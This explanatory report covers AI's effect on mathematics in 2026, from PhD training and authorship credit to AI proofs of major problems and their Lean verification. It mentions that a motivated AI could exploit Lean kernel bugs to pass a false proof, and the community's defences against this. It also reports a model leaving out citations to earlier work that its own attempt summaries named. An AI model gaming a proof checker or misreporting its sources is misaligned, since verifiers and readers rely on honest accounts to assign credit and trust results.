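Twenty-four mathematicians met at Harvard on 17 and 18 September to discuss how doctoral programmes should change. The participants listed in *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026), from Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA), included Daniel Litt, Larry Guth and Lauren Williams. After hearing from a panel of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, they drew up recommendations as a starting point for each department's own discussions. All the participants except Litt, who is at Toronto, came from US universities, so other countries' doctorates may need different solutions.

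Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), written by a group of researchers in symplectic geometry, gives more detailed advice. It tells supervisors to check whether AI can quickly solve a proposed thesis problem, just as they would check the recent literature. Because AI now handles some technical questions, thesis topics may become more open-ended, and examiners will probably expect more independence, creativity and breadth. Students should keep their prompts and the answers in something like a laboratory notebook, declare any mathematical content that came from AI, and master all of it. The group does not accept AI-generated text as a thesis manuscript. It also warns students against spending their doctorate alone with a chatbot, and wants institutions to pay for AI tools so that access doesn't depend on a student's supervisor.

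These recommendations leave students free to use AI as much or as little as they like. Manuel Rivera, a mathematician at Purdue University, is more cautious. His *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026) requires his students to disclose their use of AI and strongly advises them to limit it. He argues that mathematical maturity comes from being confused, following dead ends and finding a way out, and that a student who skips this will not be able to judge what a model produces. The disagreement is about how much unaided struggle a student needs, and Koberda thinks it will take evidence and many years' experience to find out.

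In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026), both at MIT, extend the argument from examinations to careers. Models can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help, so readers can no longer learn much about a mathematician from a list of papers. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture" based on who published a theorem first. They propose that departments rely more on sustained mathematical contact, including talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, when hiring and when training students.

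Conversation would work better than counting papers, because an expert can usually find out in a few hours whether someone understands a subject. But a committee can read a paper from an unknown candidate on another continent, and several people can check it independently. Conversation favours candidates who are confident, fluent in the committee's language and able to travel. Koberda also worries that criteria such as taste and judgement could give famous mathematicians even more power over other people's careers. He suggests using several kinds of evidence and several judges, which would help but take much more of the judges' time.

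### How many students let AI do the writing?

There is some evidence of how much AI is used in dissertations, but it only concerns writing. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, studied about 226,000 people who earned US doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics between 2019 and May 2026. They ran a commercial AI detector on the abstract of each dissertation, and on a sample of complete dissertations to confirm that the abstracts were a good guide. The detector found AI writing in 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026 and essentially none before 2023. The result for the earlier years suggests that the detector does not often mistake human writing for AI, since it would have made the same mistake then.

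Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Even if the detector flagged every dissertation that disclosed AI use, more than four in five of those it flagged had no disclosure. AI writing was more common among students from countries where English is not the main language and at lower-ranked programmes.

These figures don't show how many students used AI to make discoveries. They would count a student who proved every theorem alone and had a model polish the abstract, but miss one who took every theorem from a model and wrote it up by hand. They also combine all the sciences, and mathematicians may use AI differently from engineers or biologists.

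Gross and colleagues regard writing as an important part of training because people often discover gaps in their reasoning when they have to state it precisely. Within the same programme and year, graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Delegating the writing may have left them less prepared for research, but it is equally possible that students who had already decided to leave academia saw less reason to spend months on their prose.

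### Competitive with whom?

A dissertation can be called competitive if it is as good as the ones students submit. AI may be close to that standard, at least when a mathematician suggests the questions and someone checks the citations and tidies the exposition. But the standard dates from a time when proofs were scarce. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for mathematics in the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) use Terence Tao's phrase "proof scarcity" for that period and note that doctoral programmes developed around rewarding proofs. A result no longer sets a candidate apart when it takes only an hour to produce.

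Gowers concluded in May that a new mathematician would have to prove something that a language model can't, whereas it used to be enough to prove something new that somebody found interesting. He added that students can use the models too, so they really need to do something with AI that it can't do alone. He was unsure how far this applied outside combinatorics, which tends to start from a definite problem. Researchers in other areas often begin with a group of ideas and see where they lead, and Gowers did not know how well a model would tell the interesting observations from the dull ones.

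In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, would turn this requirement into a rule for evaluating papers. A paper would get no credit for any part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did the work by hand. It could still get credit for the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organization of a theory. In Gowers's experiment, Nathanson would keep the credit for the questions and Rajagopal for asking about small sets that imitate chains. A student who had spent two weeks finding the pairs without help would get no credit for them.

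A second Harvard meeting, held in October with 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, took a different view of that student. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) agrees that mathematicians should stop giving most of the credit to whoever proves a result first, particularly when AI can produce the argument with little work. But it recommends that departments value the expertise people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, even where AI has produced the same thing. It also recommends giving credit for posing questions and for making verified AI proofs readable. The two positions are compatible if Guo's rule applies only to papers and the summit's only to people. Hiring committees have used papers to judge people, however, so they would need other evidence, such as the talks and discussions that Etingof and Gerovitch recommend.

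Another problem with Guo's rule is that "standard AI tools" improve every few months, while a doctorate takes years. The hardest FrontierMath problems lasted fourteen months, roughly a quarter of a five-year doctorate. A student could choose a topic that no model can handle, do excellent work on it, and find at the defence that a model can quickly reproduce the results. Comparing the work with the tools that existed when the student did it would be fairer, but an employer choosing between candidates may care more about what they can still contribute.

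Gowers expects mathematical research to have "changed out of all recognition" by the time students starting now finish their doctorates, in 2029 at the earliest. He still sees value in the training, because people who have solved hard problems themselves are likely to be better at solving them with AI. According to Koberda, the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman has stopped taking on new students because he worries that a conventional research project would prepare them for a career that may no longer exist in recognizable form.

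## Which major open problems has AI settled, and what did people contribute?

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several problems that strong mathematicians had worked on for decades without success. Supervisors, who try to choose problems a doctoral student can finish in a few years, would not have assigned them. People contributed to all of these results, but some supplied little more than the question, while one developed the argument with the model over about six weeks.

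### The unit distance conjecture

If n points are placed on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. A large square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

In 1946 Erdős found that a grid can have more pairs of points at a chosen distance when that distance is longer than the grid spacing. Among the points with whole-number coordinates, each has 12 neighbours at distance 5, reached by steps such as (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 32 at distance √1105. Shrinking the grid turns either distance into 1 without changing the count. As the number of points n increases, the number of neighbours can grow without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured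 that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any positive ε, n points form at most n to the power 1 + ε pairs at distance 1 once n is large enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by constructing sets of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. According to Liu, the construction comes from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the fractions.

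Erdős's grid already has some number theory in it. The point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i is a square root of −1, and the square of its distance from the origin is (a + bi)(a − bi). The primes 5, 13 and 17, which multiply to 1105, each split into a pair of this kind:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i).

Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying the three together gives a step of length √1105. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 choices, and rotating each step by 90, 180 or 270 degrees brings the total to 32. Each further prime doubles the number of steps, but the primes that split get larger and the grid has to grow with them, so the number of steps grows slowly relative to the size of the grid.

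A number field is a system made by adding a root of a polynomial equation, such as i, a root of x² + 1 = 0, to the fractions. In a suitable field built from an equation of degree 2d, one small prime can split into d pairs instead of one pair, which gives 2ᵈ choices. The whole numbers of such a field form a grid in 2d dimensions, and a box of fixed width holds roughly Cᵈ of them for some constant C. If C is 1,000, the number of points n is about 1,000ᵈ, and each point has about 2ᵈ neighbours. Since 2 is about 1,000 to the power 0.1, that is about n to the power 0.1, a fixed power of n.

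The arrangement still has to lie in the plane. There are d ways to read each number in the field as a point in the plane, and the chosen steps have the same length in all of them. Keeping only one of these readings therefore preserves every unit distance.

Many of the choices in this outline don't correspond to any actual number in the field, and in most families of fields this loss cancels the gain as d increases. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved a theorem that provides infinite towers of fields in which the loss is limited enough that using several small primes more than makes up for it. The model's construction relies on an argument of this type. The result has too many points to draw. If δ were 0.01, for instance, the gain over n would reach a factor of ten only at 10¹⁰⁰ points.

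People had supplied both the question and the tools. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Timothy Gowers said in July that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself. That seems fair, since a person who applied Golod and Shafarevich's theorem to a puzzle about dots on a page would get credit for seeing the connection.

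Nine mathematicians then verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. Days after the announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, so the discovery probably didn't depend on anything unique to one company's system. Liu writes that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal such as the *Annals*. The result leaves open how large the number of pairs can be, and the best known upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n to the power 4/3.

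### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) is a polynomial map, and another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v), undoes it. Nothing can undo the map (x, y) → (x², y), because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0).

The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point. For a map (x, y) → (f, g), it is

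(∂f/∂x)(∂g/∂y) − (∂f/∂y)(∂g/∂x).

In the first example the determinant equals 1 everywhere. In the second it is 2x, which is 0 along the line x = 0, where the map folds the plane. If the determinant is never 0, one can undo the map near any given point. A polynomial in complex numbers that is never 0 must be constant, so the condition is that the determinant is a nonzero constant. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether one can then always undo the whole map with another polynomial map. The Jacobian conjecture was that the answer is yes.

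The counterexample that Levent Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 is a degree-7 map in three complex variables. Its Jacobian determinant is constant, but it sends two different points to the same point.

A blind search would have had little chance of finding it. Three polynomials of degree up to 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. The determinant can have terms up to degree 18, and all 1,329 of its coefficients other than the constant must be 0, which gives 1,329 equations. These equations have many solutions, but every solution people had found before July was an invertible map.

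Checking a proposed map is far easier. One computes the determinant, confirms that every term except the constant cancels, and substitutes the two points. Several mathematicians verified the result, and the computer check used Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem to Alpöge. The model worked on it during the football World Cup final on 19 July, and Alpöge announced the result in a short post on X, thanking Mathew and his "other close friend fable". The human contributions on record are choosing the problem, running the model, and writing an explanation afterwards, which Terence Tao did. Alpöge may have contributed more to the search than his joking post suggests.

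The example also works in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. Nobody knows how to remove a coordinate to get a two-dimensional example. In one dimension the conjecture is easy, since a polynomial with a constant derivative is a straight line. That leaves two dimensions, the case experts care about most, where the conjecture may still be true. T. T. Moh proved in 1983 that any counterexample there must have degree above 100, so none can have a degree as low as the new map's.

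### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The solutions came from Astra, a model it had not yet released, and each had a formal proof in Lean. Liu singles out two of them.

One of these problems is about groups. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be carried out in succession, such as the rotations of a cube. Many groups are infinite, and mathematicians would like to imitate them by shuffling a finite set. The whole numbers under addition are easy to imitate on a clock with a million hours. Moving forward by 3 and then by 4 is the same as moving forward by 7, and each of these moves shifts every hour to a different one. More complicated groups may have no perfect imitation, so mathematicians allow one that fails at a small fraction of the points. A group is sofic if every finite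 part of its multiplication table can be imitated with as small a fraction of errors as one likes.

Mikhail Gromov introduced sofic groups in 1999, but nobody knew whether every group was sofic until Astra proved that a non-sofic group exists. Mathematicians had proved several general conjectures about groups only for sofic groups. They had some hope of extending these results to all groups by showing that every group is sofic, but now need another method.

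The other result disproves a conjecture that Alain Connes made around 1980. From an infinite group one can construct a von Neumann algebra, an infinite-dimensional relative of the algebra of matrices. Very different groups often produce the same algebra, so one usually can't recover the group from it. Connes conjectured that the algebra does determine the group for certain unusually rigid groups, which have a feature called property (T). Disproving this requires two different groups of this kind with the same algebra.

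People's contribution to these ten results is harder to determine than in the other cases. According to Quanta Magazine, the only author listed is "OpenAI". When the magazine asked about a later paper with the same byline, a spokesperson replied that it was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". Such a byline does not show who picked the problems, whether staff suggested an approach, or how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

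Liu reports that researchers in the field then raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. The Lean certificates can't settle this, because a proof passes the check wherever its ideas came from. Unpublished ideas can reach a model in ordinary ways, such as through a recorded seminar, a draft on a personal web page, or a chatbot conversation that the operator keeps for training. First Proof's rule about AI systems that retain data guards against the last of these.

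An innocent explanation is also possible, because mathematicians who read the same papers often have the same idea independently, and a model trained on all of those papers could too. Someone would have to search the model's training data for the ideas and compare the dates to decide between the explanations, and OpenAI is best placed to do that. The theorems are true either way, but if the researchers are right, people supplied the decisive steps without credit, and the ten results would be weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries.

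### What the Riemann hypothesis is about

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one whole number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln x for every whole number x from 2 to n gives a very good estimate of how many primes there are up to n.

| n | Primes up to n | Error of the estimate | √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| one million | 78,498 | 130 | 1,000 |
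| one billion | 50,847,534 | 1,701 | 31,623 |
| one trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 | 1,000,000 |

The hypothesis is that the error never gets much larger than √n, in the version that *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) calls the easiest to understand. One would expect this if each number x were prime by chance, with probability 1/ln x, just as a million coin tosses tend to produce half a million heads, give or take several hundred.

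Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had found that the function also equals a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about the primes. Riemann extended the function to complex values of s and found that the places where it equals 0, called its zeros, determine the error in the estimate. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. A zero with real part β causes errors of roughly n to the power β. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from the same exceptions, β is always 1/2, so these zeros lie on one vertical line.

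Mathematicians cared about the Riemann hypothesis partly because many other results depended on it. They had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), and Alpöge's proof means these now hold without that condition. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33.

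AI had already proved a weaker statement, in one of the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the proof that month. According to Aaronson, the result places every zero within 3/8 of the line. The error is then at most about n to the power 7/8. When n is a trillion, that is around 32 billion, compared with a million for √n. But Aaronson thinks the October result already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have, so the November proof may change less in the rest of the subject than the problem's fame suggests.

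### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

The new proof traces back to the proof of an easier statement about equations in clock arithmetic. On a seven-hour clock, the equation y² = x³ + 1 has 11 solutions. For equations of this type on a clock with p hours, where p is a prime, the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. In the seven-hour example, the difference is 4 and the bound is about 5.3. This bound, proved in the 1930s, is the counterpart of √n in the estimate for primes.

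In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary way to prove bounds like this. His method is to construct a polynomial that is 0 many times over at every solution, just as (x − 3)⁵ is 0 five times over at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is 0 ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. To get the repetitions, one makes the polynomial's derivatives 0 at the same points. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody knew how to carry out this step for ordinary primes.

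Alpöge's proof replaces the repetitions with theta lifts, operations that take a highly symmetric function belonging to one group of symmetries and produce one belonging to another group. Each lift in a long chain imitates one more repetition. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says this is one of dozens of steps where the model surprised him, and he expects it to astonish other mathematicians.

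Alpöge chose the problem himself. He had planned to work on it since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. His timeline of the proof starts on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's large release. He recognized an argument in OpenAI's work as Stepanov's method without the repetitions, and guided Claude to a setting where a similar argument might work for primes. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The later steps depend on automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, a branch of number theory that he says he has not mastered.

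Quanta Magazine judges that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. An earlier attempt supports this. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had been unable to resolve the hypothesis when asked, though it had found a partial result about the zeros along the way. But the successful attempt may also have used a stronger model than the one from August. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude.

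### Checking 17 million lines

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Experts could make little sense of the note's outline, and one told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

Lean users spent the next day checking the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they had to establish. The statement had to be right, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined its wording long before because the hypothesis was already in Mathlib. The code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed on their own computers. It also had to prove that exact statement and not a similar one, so the community put Mathlib's version in a separate file and used two independent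 tools to confirm that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.

Finally, people had to check that the proof was valid. Aaronson points out that past bugs in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. To guard against this, the community exported the proof to an inert file, where any malicious code in the original could do nothing, and ran several checkers on it. Different people had written these checkers in different programming languages, so one bug was unlikely to affect them all. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

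The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems rest.

On the day of the announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct, and that nobody could reasonably claim to understand it. The checks have since answered the first objection about as well as anyone can for a proof of any length, but they have no bearing on whether anyone understands the proof.

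### From 250,000 pages to 76,000 lines

Alpöge wrote in his note that he had also produced a prose version, which he didn't publish because he thought it unreadable. Its first theorem opened with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives its real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge's note had put it at over 250,000, but the following Monday he admitted that this number was a joke and that he had made the text as long as he could. Landymore also mentions another mathematician, who says he spent more than a decade on his own proof of under 1,000 pages and released it early because of the announcement.

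The Lean version was almost as hard to read. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that it was about seven times the size of Mathlib and that only one of its files contained any comments. Volunteers who analysed it found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib had never included. When the volunteers tried to delete everything the theorem didn't use, they could remove only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled.

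On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a complete rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. One edition has about 300,000 lines, with explanations and a guide for human readers. The other has about 76,000 lines and is as short as they could make it. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, but an ordinary computer can build the short edition in an hour or two. Rubinstein checked that edition as well, and six different kernels accepted it.

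Jay estimates that 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the original corresponded to 250,000 pages. If the original corresponded to 60,000 pages, the same method gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is reliable, because a line of the short edition probably contains more mathematics than a line of the original.

Rubinstein has meanwhile been writing a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so the guide shows the structure of the argument, but readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest parts. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds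 of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules predate AI and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to Forshaw's article of 4 December.

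### The four cases compared

How easy a result is to understand seems to depend more on the length of the argument and the amount of unfamiliar theory in it than on how closely people guided the work. Alpöge contributed more to the Riemann proof than anyone is known to have contributed to the other results, yet he doesn't fully understand it. People are known to have done much less for the Jacobian counterexample, which is simple enough to check directly.

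| | Human role | Kind of result | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | Erdős posed the question; nine mathematicians checked and explained the answer | Disproof by a general construction | The nine mathematicians' explanation |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Mathew suggested the problem; Alpöge ran the model; Tao explained the answer | A single counterexample | The map itself, and Tao's explanation |
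| OpenAI's ten results (August) | No individuals named; some researchers suspect that key ideas were theirs | Solutions to ten separate problems, including at least one disproof | Results signed "OpenAI", with Lean certificates |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge chose the problem and the starting strategy and guided the model | Proof of a general theorem | Lean code, with a documented edition of 300,000 lines, and an unfinished guide of 265 pages |

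## Are the methods in AI proofs new?

A theorem can be new even if every tool in its proof is old. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for instance, depends on an argument from 1964. Methods deserve separate attention because other people can reuse them. Freiman's theorem was already known when Ruzsa proved it, so his proof mattered for its reusable method. A handful of famous cases can't show how often AI produces new, reusable methods. OpenAI's release of October 2026 provides a much larger sample.

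### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, sorted into 372 families, each about one problem or a few closely related ones. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. On average, each result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours.

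So in most cases nobody was steering the model towards a method while it worked. But it is hard to find out how the model arrived at its method, because OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

Many of the proofs also lacked a computer check. According to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), OpenAI said it had formalized the main results of 300 manuscripts, about 42%, in Lean. Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, and Liu reports that it revised fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider this number of repairs normal for new research, but a method in an unchecked manuscript may turn out not to work.

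### How Xie looked for new methods

In *What the Machine Invented* (2026), Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University examined 38 of the 372 families to find out what was new in their proofs. Xie chose them for their prominent problems, and they cover most areas of mathematics.

Claude Fable 5.1, an AI model, first read each family's manuscript, its Lean files and, where OpenAI had released one, the summary of attempts. It usually picked out up to three devices, meaning lemmas, constructions or other mechanisms that make the proof work. It traced each device through the proof, searched the literature for the same device or the most similar ones, and graded it. Xie then checked the theorem statements and some of the arguments with help from GPT-6, and corrected mistakes.

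| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| New | The search found no precedent for the device, although its parts may be classical |
| New combination | The ingredients are established, but nobody seems to have combined or applied them this way |
| Incremental | The device refines or varies an established technique |
| Unclear | The text and the comparisons don't settle the matter |

Xie gives no totals and many of the verdicts are mixed, so the counts here are rough. The overall verdict is some form of "new" for 16 families, "combination" for nine, and a mix of the two or a leaning from one towards the other for 12. The remaining family, about building a computer out of a flowing liquid, is "incremental". Xie lists a Lean proof of the main result for only eight of the 16 "new" families.

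These grades are provisional. "New" means that the search found nothing similar, and Xie notes that it could have missed a Russian paper from the 1980s or an unpublished talk. For some families, the AI reader made no fresh search and relied on a few sources and what it already knew. It may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the proofs, since both learned from much the same literature. Known methods have failed to solve famous problems, so solutions to these problems are more likely than most to contain something new. The incomplete search and the choice of problems probably both make the methods look newer than those in the release as a whole.

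### Three devices

One technique that Xie's study grades as new is in the disproof of Hadwiger's conjecture. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines. Suppose you need k colours to colour the points so that joined points always differ. Hugo Hadwiger conjectured in 1943 that the graph then contains k connected clusters that share no points, with at least one line between every two clusters.

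OpenAI's model constructed graphs in which, among any three points, at least two are joined. Each colour can therefore be used for at most two points, so a graph with m points needs at least m/2 colours. The conjecture then predicts at least m/2 clusters, but the model's graphs have fewer than 0.347m when m is large.

To make sure that no three points were all unjoined, the model used arithmetic on a clock with two hours, where 1 + 1 = 0. In the small version, give each point a label, 0 or 1, and leave two points unjoined only if their labels add up to 1. If three points with labels a, b and c were all unjoined, then

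a + b = 1, b + c = 1 and c + a = 1.

Adding the three equations gives 0 on the left, because each label appears there twice, but 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 on the right. That is impossible, so no such three points exist.

This small version can't refute the conjecture, because points with the same label are all joined to one another, and the larger of the two groups supplies at least m/2 clusters of one point each. OpenAI's model replaced the labels with much more elaborate data, which allow more varied patterns of missing lines. The extra terms still cancel around any three points and leave 0 = 1. Earlier attempts had used random-looking graphs for this step, and Xie's search found nothing like the new rule. The proof doesn't produce a graph that anyone could write down, since the number of points is 2 to a power greater than a trillion.

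The next method is to apply a known theorem in a new setting. Ross Geoghegan asked in 1979 whether Thompson's group F is amenable, and OpenAI's model proved in five pages that it isn't. F consists of the ways to stretch and squeeze a line segment onto itself in finitely many pieces, with every stretching factor a power of 2 and every break at a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, such as 3/8. Roughly, a group is amenable if it has finite sets that hardly change when you apply a given operation to all their members. The whole numbers, for example, are amenable. If you add 1 to every number from 1 to a million, the set loses only the number 1 and gains only 1,000,001.

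The proof uses a map f from a theorem that Benyamini and Sternfeld published in 1983. The map sends an infinite-dimensional ball to itself with limited stretching and moves every point by at least some fixed distance. No such map exists for an ordinary solid ball, because any continuous map from that ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was.

The model assigned a point of the infinite-dimensional ball to each of many intervals on the line segment. Each interval's point is found by averaging the points of many smaller intervals inside it and applying f to the average. F can move any two separated intervals onto any other two in the same order. If F were amenable, then no pair of intervals could differ much from any other pair when averaged over one of the finite sets that hardly change. The averages at neighbouring levels would then have to be close to one another, and therefore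 close to a single point m. But each point that goes into the upper average comes from applying f to one of the lower averages, so f(m) would also have to be close to m. This is impossible because f moves every point too far.

Xie classifies this proof as "new use, leaning new". The theorem had been in print for 43 years, but the search found no earlier use of it on this problem and no earlier version of the rule that builds each interval's point from smaller intervals.

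Another of the proofs reduces an advanced question to an elementary contradiction. An operator transforms the points of an infinite-dimensional space, and mathematicians wanted to know whether there is always a smaller part of the space that the operator, and every other operator that commutes with it, maps into itself. The model constructed an operator with no such part. If there were one, it would attach a whole number to each point of a second space, and a volume-preserving shuffle of that second space would lower every number by at least 1, which is impossible.

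This can't happen, because the shuffle would send every point numbered 10 or lower to a point numbered 9 or lower. Since the shuffle preserves volume, the points numbered 9 or lower must take up at least as much volume as those numbered 10 or lower, which leaves no volume for points numbered 10. The same argument rules out every other whole number. Each step is simple, and the originality is in finding an operator to which the argument applies. Xie's study grades this construction as new.

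### Missing citations

In some proofs, Xie's comparison found close relatives of a device in earlier work that the manuscript did not cite.

| Subject of the manuscript | Earlier work it left out | Did the model's summary of attempts name that work? |
|---|---|---|
| The motion of charged particles (Vlasov–Maxwell equations) | Cheverry and Ibrahim, 2025 | Yes, six times |
| A formula for disordered magnets (Mézard–Parisi) | Mourrat and Panchenko; Barbier and Panchenko | Yes |
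| How closely fractions can approximate π | Masser, 1981; Fischler and Nakamaye, 2014 | Xie reports no mention |
| The speed of matrix multiplication | Alman and Li, 2026 | No summary released |
| Sets containing a line segment in every direction (Kakeya) | Rios and Sawyer | No summary released |
| Counting intersections in algebra (Serre positivity) | Suslin and Voevodsky | No summary released |

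In the first two cases, the model evidently had information about the earlier work but did not cite it in the paper. A reader who trusted the bibliography would have given the model too much credit. In the other four cases, the model may have retained the idea without its source, or found it independently. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without a fuller record of how the model worked. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release, OpenAI promised better citations in future releases.

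Some of the results themselves had close predecessors. On 22 September, two weeks before the release, R. Tanaka posted a solution of Naimark's problem, a question about infinite-dimensional algebras. The OpenAI manuscript acknowledges Tanaka's solution. Xie lists at least three other results for which closely related human or AI-assisted work appeared before the release.

### Reusing a lemma

If a proof technique is valuable beyond the theorem it first proved, other people should be able to use it elsewhere. Xie tried to reuse a lemma from a manuscript about circuits made of AND and OR gates. OpenAI's model had found a computing problem that is hard for circuits with three layers of gates. For any constant A, a three-layer circuit that solves the problem on n-bit inputs needs more than 2^(A√n) gates once n is large enough.

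A standard way to prove such a bound is to fix most of the inputs at random and study the simpler circuit that remains. If each input stays free with probability p, and each basic condition in the circuit involves at most k inputs, the usual tool helps only when pk is below 1/5. The new lemma works for any fixed pk. Xie combined it with known techniques to obtain bounds for circuits with any fixed number of layers. For three layers, the new bound is also stronger than the one in OpenAI's manuscript. Xie has stated the result but left its proof for a separate paper.

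Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis is a more striking example of reuse because it started from an argument in the same release. That argument is related to Stepanov's method of 1969, so its central idea is old.

In the 38 families, Xie found no new foundational theory, no new conjecture, and no new kind of object comparable to perfectoid spaces. This is only limited evidence about AI's limits, because OpenAI gave the model problems to solve and Xie looked for devices inside the solutions. A mathematician given the same problems would also have had little reason to propose a theory.

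### Does AI only recombine what it has read?

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay published in August on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, divides AI's recent results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It puts the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in the first group and the unit distance result in the second. According to the essay, a specialist in algebraic number theory who had set out to refute the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded. No such specialist had a reason to try, but a model trained on text about every field doesn't need one.

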